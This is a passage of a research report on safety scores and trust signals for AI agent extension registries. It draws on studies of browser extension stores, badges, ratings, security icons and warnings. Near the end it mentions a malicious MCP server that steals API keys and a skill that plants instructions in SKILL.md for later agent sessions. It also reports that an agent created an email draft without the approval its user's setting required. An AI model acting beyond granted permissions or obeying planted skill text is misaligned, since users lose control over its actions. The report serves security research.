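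The Purdue group's categories would also need some changes. Damage to data should probably have its own score, because an agent that edits files can delete or corrupt someone's work. The experts mentioned such damage only when sorting permissions. Device stability may matter less.

Scores could also help people who never look at them. The Purdue researchers argue that visible scores give developers a reason to use less personal information, and Gopavaram and colleagues say that even small changes in people's choices could add up across a market. Their experiments didn't observe developers, so this remains a prediction. The prediction is less certain for agent extensions because publishers may be able to improve a skill's score without reducing its access.

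## What store approval, badges and ratings vouch for

In the app experiments, star ratings and familiar names often outweighed a safety score. Agent registries also show stars and download counts, and some stores add badges such as "verified" or "featured". Browser extensions, which are small programs that add features to a web browser, resemble agent extensions in that they often come from strangers and can reach a lot of private data. Google opened its store for browser extensions, the Chrome Web Store, in 2011, so there is a long record of how reliable these signs are.

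### How a store reviews an extension

To publish in the Chrome Web Store, a developer uploads a package containing the extension's code and a list of the permissions it needs. Automated tests confirm that it installs. After the developer submits it, automated systems and human reviewers check it against the store's policies. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, reviewers may look more closely if the developer or the extension is new, if it requests dangerous permissions, or if much of the code has changed. They have to verify that the extension needs each permission, so an extension that can read every web page takes longer to review. Most reviews finish within a few days.

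Updates go through the same system. Google also periodically rechecks published extensions, and user complaints can trigger a review. For a minor violation, the developer usually gets 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. During that time, people can still install the extension, and Google doesn't tell the extension's users about the violation. For a more serious violation, Google removes the listing, but the extension keeps running in browsers that already have it. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks, Chrome disables the extension and notifies its users, who can turn it back on. When Google finds malware, it disables the extension on every device, and users can't turn it back on.

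Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes most extensions before people review them. When it introduced automatic review for its newer extension format, it said that human reviewers would check the published extensions in order of risk. Extensions with very many users get a human review before each new version appears, according to an email to developers quoted in *Add-on Review Questions*. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* require developers whose code is machine-generated to supply the original source and instructions for rebuilding the package.

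Human reviewers are scarce. Mozilla (2020) called human review the most reliable way to verify an extension, but said it could guarantee such review for only a small number of extensions. Microsoft has automated many routine checks in its Edge browser store so that reviewers can spend more time on complex cases. In *Chrome Web Store updates* (2026), Bay reported a sharp rise in submissions and announced that Google would limit publishers to two extensions by default. Agent registries face the same problem, and it is growing faster there. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days.

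### What each badge certifies

Chrome's Established Publisher badge shows that a developer has verified their identity and consistently followed Google's policies. Google grants it automatically, and new developers need at least a few months to qualify. Nearly 75 percent of extensions have the badge, according to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*.

The Featured badge was more selective. Chrome team members evaluated each extension by hand, looking at its design, technical quality, respect for privacy and the clarity of its store page. They mainly judged quality, although a cautious user could easily have mistaken the badge for a security check. In August 2026, Bay announced that Google would end the badge later in the year because higher standards for all extensions had made it less meaningful.

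Mozilla's Recommended badge comes closest to a security guarantee. Staff security experts examine an extension before Mozilla grants the badge, and they fully review every new version before it appears in the store. This review can take up to two weeks. In 2020 the programme covered only a little over 100 extensions. Extensions that Mozilla's staff don't review regularly carry a caution message, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are unsafe, according to Mozilla's *About Add-on Badges*.

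| Mark | What it certifies | Review of new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store listing | The store's review found no policy violation | Ordinary store review |
| Established Publisher | Verified identity and a good record | Ordinary store review |
| Featured (ending in 2026) | Good design, technical quality and store page | Ordinary store review |
| Mozilla Recommended | Security, quality and usefulness | Full technical review before publication |

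Publishers can't buy these badges. But Google may rank extensions with badges higher in search results and promote them elsewhere, so a dishonest publisher has good reason to want one.

### Malicious extensions that passed review

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examined 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. For one extension, TeleApp, the gap was eight and a half years.

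The researchers consider 380 days a lower bound, since an extension could have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could be too high for extensions that got their instructions from a server, since those could have turned malicious long after their last update.

The malicious extensions had about 280 million users in total when Google removed them, counting people who had several of them more than once. A quarter of them had more than 5,000 users, while only a quarter of the extensions with no known problems had more than 220. Popularity was no sign of safety, although Google may be more likely to discover malware in popular extensions.

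According to Techzine's *'Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store'*, Google responded that less than 1 percent of extensions now contain malware. The study's figures suggest a higher share for the earlier period. Google removed about ten malicious extensions a day, so if each had been in the store for 380 days, there would have been about 3,800 at any one time, or roughly 3 percent of the catalogue. The estimate is crude, and the share may well have fallen since. In the first days of October 2020, Google removed almost all of a group of more than 800 nearly identical extensions, mostly wallpapers for new browser tabs.

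Reviewers also treated identical code differently. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with the same background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed between the removals. Another developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. The new limit on extensions per publisher should make it harder to publish on this scale, but it doesn't affect extensions already in the store.

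Store approval is even weaker evidence that an extension has no accidental security flaws. In 2021, researchers identified 184 extensions as vulnerable to attack, and about half were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later.

### What can change after approval

Some packages have passed review and been changed later. In one of the longest-running cases, a group that the security company Koi named ShadyPanda published useful browser extensions for years before making them malicious. SecurityWeek's *Chrome, Edge Extensions Caught Tracking Users, Creating Backdoors* describes five extensions, three of them published in 2018 and 2019, that became malicious through an update in mid-2024. They then contacted a server every hour and ran whatever code it sent, with full access to the browser's functions. Koi saw them collect the addresses of the pages people visited. According to Security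 Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the code also behaved harmlessly when someone opened the browser's developer tools, which would have made it harder to investigate.

SecurityWeek reports that Google had given all five extensions "Featured" and "Verified" status, but Koi's summary in *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, as posted by nicolaasjan, attributes the badges to only some of the group's extensions and names one, Clean Master. "Verified" presumably refers to the Established Publisher badge.

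Both badges may have been accurate when Google granted them. Clean Master worked, and its publisher had a clean record. Requiring a good record deters attackers who want quick results, but patient ones can build a record and wait until enough people trust the extension. The badges also explain only part of the campaign's reach. These five extensions had about 300,000 users, while five others from the same publisher in Microsoft's store had about 4 million installs.

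Publishers can sometimes change what an extension does without releasing an update. The code for an Amazon Alexa voice skill can run on the developer's own server, and Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues showed in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) that a developer could change that code after Amazon had approved the skill. Chrome's newer extension format addresses this by requiring all code to be in the package that Google reviews. The same rule would protect agent users less, because ordinary text can also direct an agent, as money-radar's product list did.

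An extension can also change owners, and the new owner inherits users who chose to trust the previous one. Google's support team handles transfers between developers, and a change of owner isn't among the examples Google gives of reasons for a closer review.

### When the wrong publishers want the badge

People tend to assume that a mark covers more than it does. According to *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), many users inherently trust the extensions in Chrome's store. The iPhone users interviewed about privacy labels assumed that Apple had written or checked developers' declarations. If people trust a mark regardless of what it vouches for, those who struggle most to earn trust gain the most from getting one.

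Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this with seals that companies displayed on their websites. The best known came from TRUSTe, which mostly relied on sites to describe their own privacy practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each form it found to see which sites sent junk mail, and it checked the programs that sites offered for spyware by installing them. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, treated its ratings as a measure of whether a site deserved trust.

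Of the 924 TRUSTe members in the comparison, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, and here untrustworthy sites were about twice as likely to have it. Complex commercial sites could explain some of the gap, because they both sought seals and had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, TRUSTe members still did significantly worse.

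Economists call this adverse selection. It can make publishers with badges more likely to be hostile than those without, even if the registry catches some attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a registry has 1,000 honest publishers and 20 hostile ones. Only 100 of the honest publishers apply for a badge, since most don't need it, but 16 of the hostile ones do. The registry approves every honest applicant and catches half of the hostile ones, so 8 of the 108 publishers with badges are hostile (7.4 percent), compared with 12 of the 912 without (1.3 percent). The registry would have to catch 14 of the 16 hostile applicants for the two groups to be equally risky.

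TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that about 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither point rules out adverse selection. In the example, rejecting 12 percent of applicants would mean rejecting 14, which would rule it out only if all 14 were hostile.

TRUSTe's stronger defence is that its seal certified a site's privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked mostly at junk mail and unwanted software. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman accepts that the two measures differ, but argues that users see a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That broader reading is the one that matters when users decide whether to trust a site.

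The seals may have lasted because people were slow to notice the change in membership. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and none of the 61 it had in July 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy. TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, since its members paid for certification. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years.

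Stricter checks seem to help. BBBOnLine, a competing programme, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 members in the comparison were untrustworthy. That is fewer than the seven or so expected in a group of that size, but chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. The programme had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. Mozilla's small Recommended programme suggests that careful review of extensions is just as hard to expand.

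Adverse selection should be less of a problem for the Established Publisher badge, because Google grants it automatically, without an application. The risk is greater when a registry lets publishers request a "verified" mark and checks only an email address.

### Ratings and fake reviews

Bay recommends Chrome's revised star rating as the strongest signal of an extension's quality now that the Featured badge is ending. The rating may be a good guide to whether an extension works, but Hsu and colleagues found that it was almost no help in identifying malware. Among rated extensions, the median was 5 stars for those with no known problems and 4.997 for those with malware. An extension can work perfectly while copying a user's browsing history, and a satisfied user has no reason to leave a bad review.

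Having no ratings was slightly more informative, since 52 percent of the malicious extensions had none, compared with 32 percent of the ones with no known problems. If 1 percent of extensions were malicious, one with no ratings would have about a 1.6 percent chance of being malicious, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

Publishers can also fake reviews. Koi Security described a campaign of Firefox extensions that stole login details for cryptocurrency wallets, and many of the extensions had hundreds of fake five-star reviews. In *Chrome Web Store Curation and Reviews*, Google acknowledges that it doesn't verify that reviews and ratings are authentic. Hsu and colleagues doubt that faking was widespread among the extensions they studied, because about half of the malicious ones had no reviews. Ratings still failed to identify the malware, so removing fake reviews would not by itself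 make ratings a sign of safety.

Google's new rating gives more weight to recent reviews. This should help when an extension gets visibly worse after an update or a change of owner, because old praise will count for less against new complaints. It could also make the rating easier to fake, because a publisher would need fewer new reviews to change the average.

### Stars, downloads and comments on ClawHub

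Xiong and Zhang found in June 2026 that 77.86 percent of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 percent had a comment. Those comments were of little use to someone choosing a skill, because ClawHub had stopped displaying their text and showed only how many there were.

The lack of feedback is somewhat less serious for people who stick to popular skills. The top tenth of skills received 46.93 percent of all downloads, while half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer, so the typical download is probably of a skill with more feedback than the typical listing. But a download count doesn't show how many people read the skill or kept using it.

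Xiong and Zhang searched the text of skills for signs of 12 kinds of access, such as running commands or using passwords, and found at least one in 84 percent of the readable skills that had no stars or comments. The search was so broad that a web address could count as a sign of network access, so many of these skills may be harmless. Skills with comments showed slightly more signs of access on average, so a lack of comments didn't indicate a riskier skill.

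The researchers also tested whether simple features predicted which skills would still be listed about three weeks later. The features were downloads, stars, number of files, whether a skill had scripts or more than one version, and how many scripts and versions it had. None was a stable predictor. In the full catalogue, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among skills created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. A registry that included download counts in a safety score could therefore reward a skill for something that counted against it a few months earlier.

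Continued listing is also a poor measure of safety. Some skills disappear because their publishers lose interest, and a malicious skill can stay listed because nobody has caught it. The test was short, and 97.5 percent of skills were still listed at the end. The results are a reason to distrust simple popularity measures, but they can't show which skills are dangerous.

Automated scans cover far more skills than users' comments do. Each of ClawHub's three scanners had a usable result for at least 97 percent of skills, and almost every listing named an owner. But neither a scan result nor a named owner means that a person has read the skill. Someone who copies a skill from a colleague or a code repository may not see a scan result.

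### What vetting achieves

Studies of malware in a store count only the malware that passed review. They can't measure how many extensions reviewers rejected or how many attackers never tried, so a review process could stop most attacks and still have a long list of failures. Google removed 25,830 extensions for malware or policy violations in the period that Hsu and colleagues studied, or about 25 a day. An ordinary user could not have found most of them by reading store pages.

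Review may also limit the damage that attackers can do once they get past it. Many harmless extensions asked for access to all websites, but the malicious ones more often listed particular Google addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the malicious extensions' developers may have wanted to avoid the closer review that broad access triggers. If so, the threat of review reduced what the malware could reach. But the evidence is weak, because large groups of copied extensions shared one list of addresses, and people who want to redirect Google searches may not need access to anything else.

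Targeted checks let a store assign its few human reviewers to the extensions where they are most likely to find something. Mozilla's *Crypto wallet scams* describes a system that automatically estimates the risk of each new wallet extension and alerts a reviewer if the risk is high. Mozilla has found hundreds of scam wallets over several years, and the system is meant to stop them before they attract many users. Stores can also recheck old extensions when they learn about a new kind of attack, which protects people who still have an extension installed but stopped thinking about it long ago.

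For people who have already installed an extension, a store's ability to disable it may matter more than any badge. Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* explains that when Mozilla blocks a harmful extension, Firefox disables it and users can't override the decision. Removing a listing does much less. Koi's researcher wrote that browsers infected by ShadyPanda still contained the means for a full attack after the stores had taken the extensions down. An agent registry that only removes a malicious skill's page likewise protects people who look for it later but leaves installed copies working.

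## How people respond to browser security icons and warnings

A registry can show a safety score on an extension's page, or it can make people respond to a warning before they install. Web browsers have used both methods for years, with passive marks that appear beside the content without interrupting people and active warnings that block the page until people choose what to do. Browsers use them mostly against phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one to collect passwords. In most studies, people overlooked or misread the passive marks. Many more people obeyed the active warnings, though often without understanding them.

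### Toolbars that rated websites

In September 2006, one download site offered 84 anti-phishing tools, according to *Phinding Phish*. Many were toolbars that showed information about each site a person visited. Netcraft's toolbar displayed a risk rating. Stanford University's SpoofGuard added up signs of fraud and showed the result as a green, yellow or red light, much like a registry's safety score.

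Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested three kinds of toolbar in *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?* (2006). Thirty people, ten for each toolbar, played a personal assistant handling someone else's email, which included some messages that led to fake sites. People fell for 45 percent of the attacks with a toolbar that gave neutral facts, such as the site's address and country. They fell for 38 percent with one that showed who had vouched for the site's encrypted connection, and 33 percent with one that gave a verdict, as SpoofGuard did.

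With so few participants, the differences between the toolbars could easily be due to chance. The verdict may have helped a little, but a third of the attacks still succeeded, even though the researchers had asked participants to pay attention to the toolbar. Some never looked at it. Others noticed something suspicious but explained it away because the page looked right. One participant who noticed that a supposed Yahoo site was in Brazil suggested that Yahoo might have opened a branch there.

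People also had some reason to distrust these tools. In a Carnegie Mellon test reported in Virus Bulletin's *McAfee in anti-phishing confusion* (2006), SpoofGuard caught more than 75 percent of phishing sites but also flagged 38 percent of legitimate ones. At those rates, if one site in a hundred were fake, only about 2 percent of its warnings would be right, and someone who learned to ignore them would lose very little on most days.

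### When a reassuring mark disappears

A safety mark only protects people if they notice when it's missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank, most of them students. Some played the role of a doctor with a test account, and others used their own accounts and passwords. Each person logged in several times as the researchers made the site look less and less secure.

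The researchers first removed the browser's lock icon and "https", which normally show that a connection is encrypted. All 63 people whose behaviour they could verify entered their passwords anyway. Even allowing for chance, this result suggests that no more than about 5 percent of similar customers would have withheld their passwords.

Next, the researchers removed a picture that each customer had chosen in advance. The bank showed the picture at every login and told customers not to enter a password without it. The researchers replaced it with a notice, with "maintenance" misspelled, saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of 60 people, 58 logged in, including 23 of the 25 using their own accounts. The notice gave participants an innocent explanation for the missing picture, as a real attacker's notice would.

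Finally, a full-page warning replaced the password page, and behaviour changed: 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts stopped, compared with only 13 of the 35 who were playing a role. Across all three tests, people with their own money at risk behaved significantly more cautiously than role-players. Wu and colleagues' participants were also playing a role, so their results may exaggerate how careless people are. But role-playing can't explain why nobody reacted to the missing lock, because people using their own accounts ignored it too.

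Some of the harm came from false reassurance. Several banks told customers that seeing their picture was enough to know they could safely enter a password. This wasn't true, because an attacker could fetch the picture from the real bank and display it. At least one participant disregarded the final warning because the correct picture had appeared.

### What the lock meant and what people thought it meant

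The lock icon certified much less than people assumed. It appeared when a browser used HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between the browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or change it. The browser also checks a certificate, a file in which an outside organisation vouches that the server belongs to the web address. Neither the encryption nor the certificate shows whether the people who run the site are honest. A thief can register an address that looks like a bank's, get a certificate for it and collect passwords over an encrypted connection.

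In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) asked 1,329 Chrome users about the icon they had just seen while browsing. Of the 733 who saw the green lock, about 40 percent described the connection and 36 percent mentioned security in general, such as "Secure site". Only about 3 percent clearly wrote that the lock meant the site was trustworthy. People were worse at interpreting the symbol for an unencrypted page, which looked like a blank sheet of paper. Only 21 percent said it meant the page or connection was not secure.

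These answers probably overstate how well the public understood the icons. Most respondents came through technology news sites or Chrome's extension store, and 90 percent were men. Respondents who answered "secure site" could also have been making the mistake the researchers were looking for.

Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, later asked 1,880 people what the browser's lock icon meant and let them pick several answers from a list (*It builds trust with the customers*, 2022). Only 11 percent picked the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59 percent picked it along with other meanings, and 30 percent left it out, missing the only thing the lock certified. About half thought the lock meant that it was safe to enter data on the site. The 11 percent figure is strict, since it excludes people who also ticked "the website is secure", which some may have taken to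 mean the same thing.

The survey also measured how this confusion could affect decisions by having respondents look at a page from an unfamiliar online shop and say whether they would continue with an order. With a lock in the address bar, 74 percent said they would, compared with 53 percent with a neutral settings icon and 50 percent with no icon. The shop was the same each time, so the lock made people more willing to buy although it gave no information about the seller. Among people who mentioned the lock when explaining their judgement, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of the others.

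This survey result seems to contradict Schechter and colleagues, whose participants ignored the missing lock. The results probably differ because the survey asked people to judge the shop's security, which prompted them to look for clues, and because the purchase was imaginary. Even so, only about a quarter mentioned the missing lock. Seeing a lock could reassure people who were looking for reassurance, but a missing one did little to protect people who were busy with something else.

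### Why Chrome dropped the lock

The lock also became less informative as encryption spread. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), only 14 percent of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS in 2013. By 2023, more than 95 percent of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The lock therefore can't help users tell phishing sites from legitimate ones, even if they notice it.

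Chrome's team redesigned the lock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but the misunderstanding remained. In May 2023 the team announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the lock with a "tune" icon, a picture of sliders that usually stands for settings. The team chose it partly because sliders don't suggest trustworthiness. People who click the icon can still find the lock next to a plain statement about the connection. Chrome also kept marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure", so the address bar now labels only the exceptions.

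The 2016 research supports marking insecure sites rather than secure ones, since people reacted more strongly to the negative label. In a survey by Felt and colleagues, 29 percent of respondents said they would feel very or extremely safe on a site marked with a green lock and the word "Secure", while 58 percent said they would feel not at all safe on one marked with a black circle and "Not secure". People may react less strongly outside a survey, when they actually want to use the page.

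### A company's name in the address bar

Extended-validation certificates were one response to the lock's weakness. To get one, a business pays extra and goes through days or weeks of checks on its legal identity. Browsers used to show the certified company's name beside the web address, so in theory a customer could notice that a fake bank site lacked the bank's name.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people relied on the company name that Chrome showed in the address bar for sites with extended validation certificates. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name for a randomly chosen 1 percent of users and kept it for another 1 percent. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have left sites sooner, submitted fewer forms or avoided filling in their credit card details. Most measures of behaviour didn't change.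 People who saw the name were more likely to click on it, and one of the 20 most visited sites with these certificates had slightly fewer visits when the name was hidden.

The experiment was far larger and more realistic than earlier laboratory studies, but it took place on legitimate sites, so a missing name might still make someone look more closely at a site that was already suspicious. The researchers also tried 14 variations on how browsers display company names and web addresses. None significantly improved people's understanding of a login page's security or identity, so the problem was probably not just poor design.

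The company name could also mislead people who did read it. The finance site mint.com appeared under the name of its owner, Intuit Inc., which a customer might not recognise. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate with the same name as the well-known payments firm. Like publisher badges in extension stores, the certificate verified identity but not honesty. Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar later in 2019.

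### Warnings that interrupt

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared passive and active warnings. Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a shopping study. They bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email to confirm the orders. The researchers had also sent them fake messages saying that the order would be cancelled unless they clicked a link, and nearly everyone clicked.

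Firefox dimmed the fake page and put a warning on top of it. Internet Explorer showed a full-page warning for confirmed phishing sites and a small box for sites that only looked suspicious. The box offered no choices or advice, and a person who was typing when it appeared could dismiss it by accident. A control group saw no warning.

| Warning | People | Read a warning fully | Understood it | Gave information to a fake site |
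|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | – | 9 |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning. Both active warnings helped, but Firefox's helped significantly more. The researchers assigned people according to the browser they already used, so differences between the users could explain some of that gap. But the groups were similar in age and experience, and people's comments suggest that familiarity may have weakened Internet Explorer's warning. Half of the Internet Explorer group thought they had seen the full-page warning before, and the browser used a similar page for much less serious certificate problems.

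Warnings in everyday use also work better than the early laboratory studies suggested. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected on more than 25 million warnings to measure the click-through rate, the share of warnings after which people continued to the site. The table uses the paper's figures, with the rate for Chrome's certificate warnings as reported in Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

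| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | About 10% | About 25% |
| Certificate problem | 33% | 70% |

Most people therefore turned back from malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. Certificate warnings did much worse in Chrome than in Firefox. But Firefox let people save an exception for a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on later visits, so one person who trusted one site could add many click-throughs to Chrome's total. Chrome's 70 percent click-through rate doesn't mean, then, that its users were twice as reckless. Google engineers later showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, which closed only part of the gap.

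A click-through rate also doesn't measure how often users chose correctly, because it includes both people who mistakenly continue to a phishing site and people who are probably right to continue to their own university's site after its certificate expires.

### Obeying a warning without understanding it

In the talk *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt listed three goals: warn people only during an attack, get them to understand the warning, and get them to follow its advice. SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS. Chrome's redesign of its certificate warning showed that a warning can meet one of the last two goals much better than the other.

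Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described the redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings: Comprehension and Adherence* (2015). They rewrote the warning in simpler language and named what an attacker might steal, such as passwords or credit card numbers. They also used "opinionated design", which makes the safe choice look like the obvious one. A bright button was labelled "Back to safety", and people who wanted to continue had to open an "Advanced" section to find the link.

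In a field experiment, the share of people who turned back after seeing a browser warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Comprehension improved far less, and the researchers concluded that they had failed to produce a warning that people understood well.

The two results are compatible because following a warning is much easier than understanding it. To understand it, someone has to learn from a few lines of text that another party might be intercepting the connection, what that party could take, and how likely a false alarm is. To follow the advice, they only have to press the largest button. Two people in Egelman and colleagues' study never read the warning. They closed the window and retried the link from the email four or five times, then decided that the website was broken, which left them as safe as someone who had understood the warning. About a third of the people who heeded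 a warning still believed that the email was real and that leaving the site would cancel their order.

Such a design protects people, but it doesn't give them what they need for consent. This matters more for people who continue than for those who turn back, who haven't agreed to anything. Finding a link under "Advanced" shows that a person was determined to continue, but it doesn't show that they understood the risk, so a company isn't justified in treating that click as informed acceptance.

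Steering users is easiest to defend when nearly everyone would make the same choice if they knew the facts. Nobody benefits from giving a password to a fake bank or installing an extension that steals passwords. But a legitimate skill with a lot of access may suit the student and not the lawyer, so a design that steers both towards the same choice will be wrong for one of them.

### Habituation and false alarms

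Habituation may explain why some Android users stopped reading permission lists, and it probably affected the phishing experiment too. Participants who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full and more likely to ignore it. One said they always ignored such messages, and another said every earlier warning had been a false alarm. These are correlations among 47 people, and those who recognised the warning may have differed from the others in other ways.

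In the first of two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2018), participants viewed security warnings every day for a working week while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention fell as the warnings repeated and only partly recovered overnight. When the researchers varied a warning's appearance, attention fell much less.

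The second experiment is closer to installing an extension. For three weeks, participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This suggests that habituation affects decisions as well as attention. However, changing how warnings look doesn't fix the underlying problem if most of them aren't worth reading.

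Browser certificate warnings had this problem. Felt found many causes of errors besides the attacks and website owners' mistakes she had expected. A computer's clock may be wrong, antivirus software may intercept the connection, or a hotel's Wi-Fi may redirect people to its login page. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that practically all certificate warnings were false alarms, and that ignoring them was therefore rational. The time people would spend heeding every warning could be worth more than what they would lose to attacks.

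Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 certificate warnings signal a real attack, and a new design persuades an extra 30 percent of people to turn back, whether the warning is right or wrong. For every 1,000 warnings, the design protects one or two more people from an attack and turns almost 300 more away from legitimate sites. That may still be worthwhile if an attack would do serious harm and the people turned away from legitimate sites can easily return later. But people who see false alarms also learn to assume that the next warning is probably false.

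Later evidence suggests that habituation isn't the whole explanation. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen real warnings. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, which varied with the situation, and no single reason, such as habituation, dominated. The survey could have missed some habituation, because people who had stopped paying attention may not have known to report it. But browser warnings had also improved by then, and most people see full-page warnings less often than laboratory participants do. Habituation probably results from showing too many warnings, which designers can avoid.

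### What carries over to a clean score

A high safety score has the same weakness as the lock. It means that a scanner found few problems in the files it read, but people will probably take it to mean that the extension is trustworthy. This mistake may be even easier to make with a score, because a "safety score" of 94 appears to measure safety, while a lock only suggests it. Chrome removed the general symbol and kept the precise statement one click away. A registry could likewise replace "94, Excellent" with "No known malware found in version 2.1", which is a narrower statement and harder to misread.

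Most skills on agentskill.sh score 90 or more, so a high score there is already more like the browser lock icon in 2023, when most sites had one, than in 2013, when few did. If a registry shows no score for an unscanned skill, few people are likely to notice. The page would have to say "Not scanned", or the agent would have to refuse to install the skill until a scan had finished.

A good score may also make users less likely to heed later warnings. The bank customer trusted the familiar, comforting picture over a full-page warning. Similarly, someone who installed the email skill because it scored 94 might dismiss an agent's warning that the skill was about to send messages to an unknown address.

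### What carries over to a low score

The browser studies suggest that a low score in the corner of an extension's page will have little effect, but a similar mark did change people's choices in the app store experiments. This is probably because participants in the app experiments were comparing products, so any visible difference could help them decide. People logging in to a bank had already decided, and the mark was a distraction from their task. Someone browsing a dozen email skills is also comparing products, so a score could help them choose. Someone who has followed a colleague's link to one skill and is copying the installation command has already decided, and will probably need an interruption to notice a problem.

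A registry should interrupt people rarely, and only for findings that are nearly always right. If ClawHub interrupted people for every skill that SkillSpector flags, its warnings would soon become routine. agentskill.sh warns about far fewer skills, but some of those are security tools that its scanner probably flagged by mistake. The people most interested in security may therefore be among the first to learn that the warning is often wrong.

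Confirmed malware justifies the strongest design, a full-page warning with a prominent way out and no resemblance to everyday messages. For a legitimate extension with broad access, the same design would make more people heed the warning, but it would also deter people who have good reason to install the extension. They need a message that states the consequence, such as "This skill can send email from your account", and offers a real alternative, such as installing it with read-only permission. Internet Explorer's passive warning box offered no alternative, and most people who saw it could not say what they were supposed to do.

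## How people judge the permission requests of AI agents

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people install an agent extension after seeing a numeric safety score for it. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how people respond when an agent asks for permission to do something. Most of the requests in these studies are made at run time, just before the agent acts, so they come after the decision to install, which a score is meant to inform.

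Three small studies examine situations closer to the decision to install an extension. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), 20 people chose MCP servers from a simulated catalogue to build a travel-planning agent, without knowing that some were malicious. One posed as a weather service and secretly stole API keys. The study tested whether people might install such servers, but not whether a score would stop them. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class in which students inspected three risky skills with a worksheet and a scanner. One skill added text to a SKILL.md file, where it could instruct the agent in later sessions. The researchers wanted to know how the students' confidence and reasoning changed.

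In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), ten people ran a security audit of their agent, followed a guide to fix the problems, and scanned again. Their average score on a questionnaire about security knowledge and attitudes rose from 3.29 to 3.61, but their awareness of risk fell from 3.80 to 3.60. The researchers suggest that vague worry had turned into practical knowledge. The audit could also have reassured people too much, as the browser lock did. But the drop is so small that two of the ten people lowering their answer by one point would account for it.

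### What agents ask today

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that the agents tended either to prompt users constantly or to decide automatically in ways users could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

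Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created a draft email without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the action as not requiring approval. A language model had apparently decided that the user's request implied permission. Someone who chose this setting for the email skill would reasonably expect to see every action before it happened.

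Withdrawing permission was also difficult. The researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a folder once it had been granted. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### Approval fatigue

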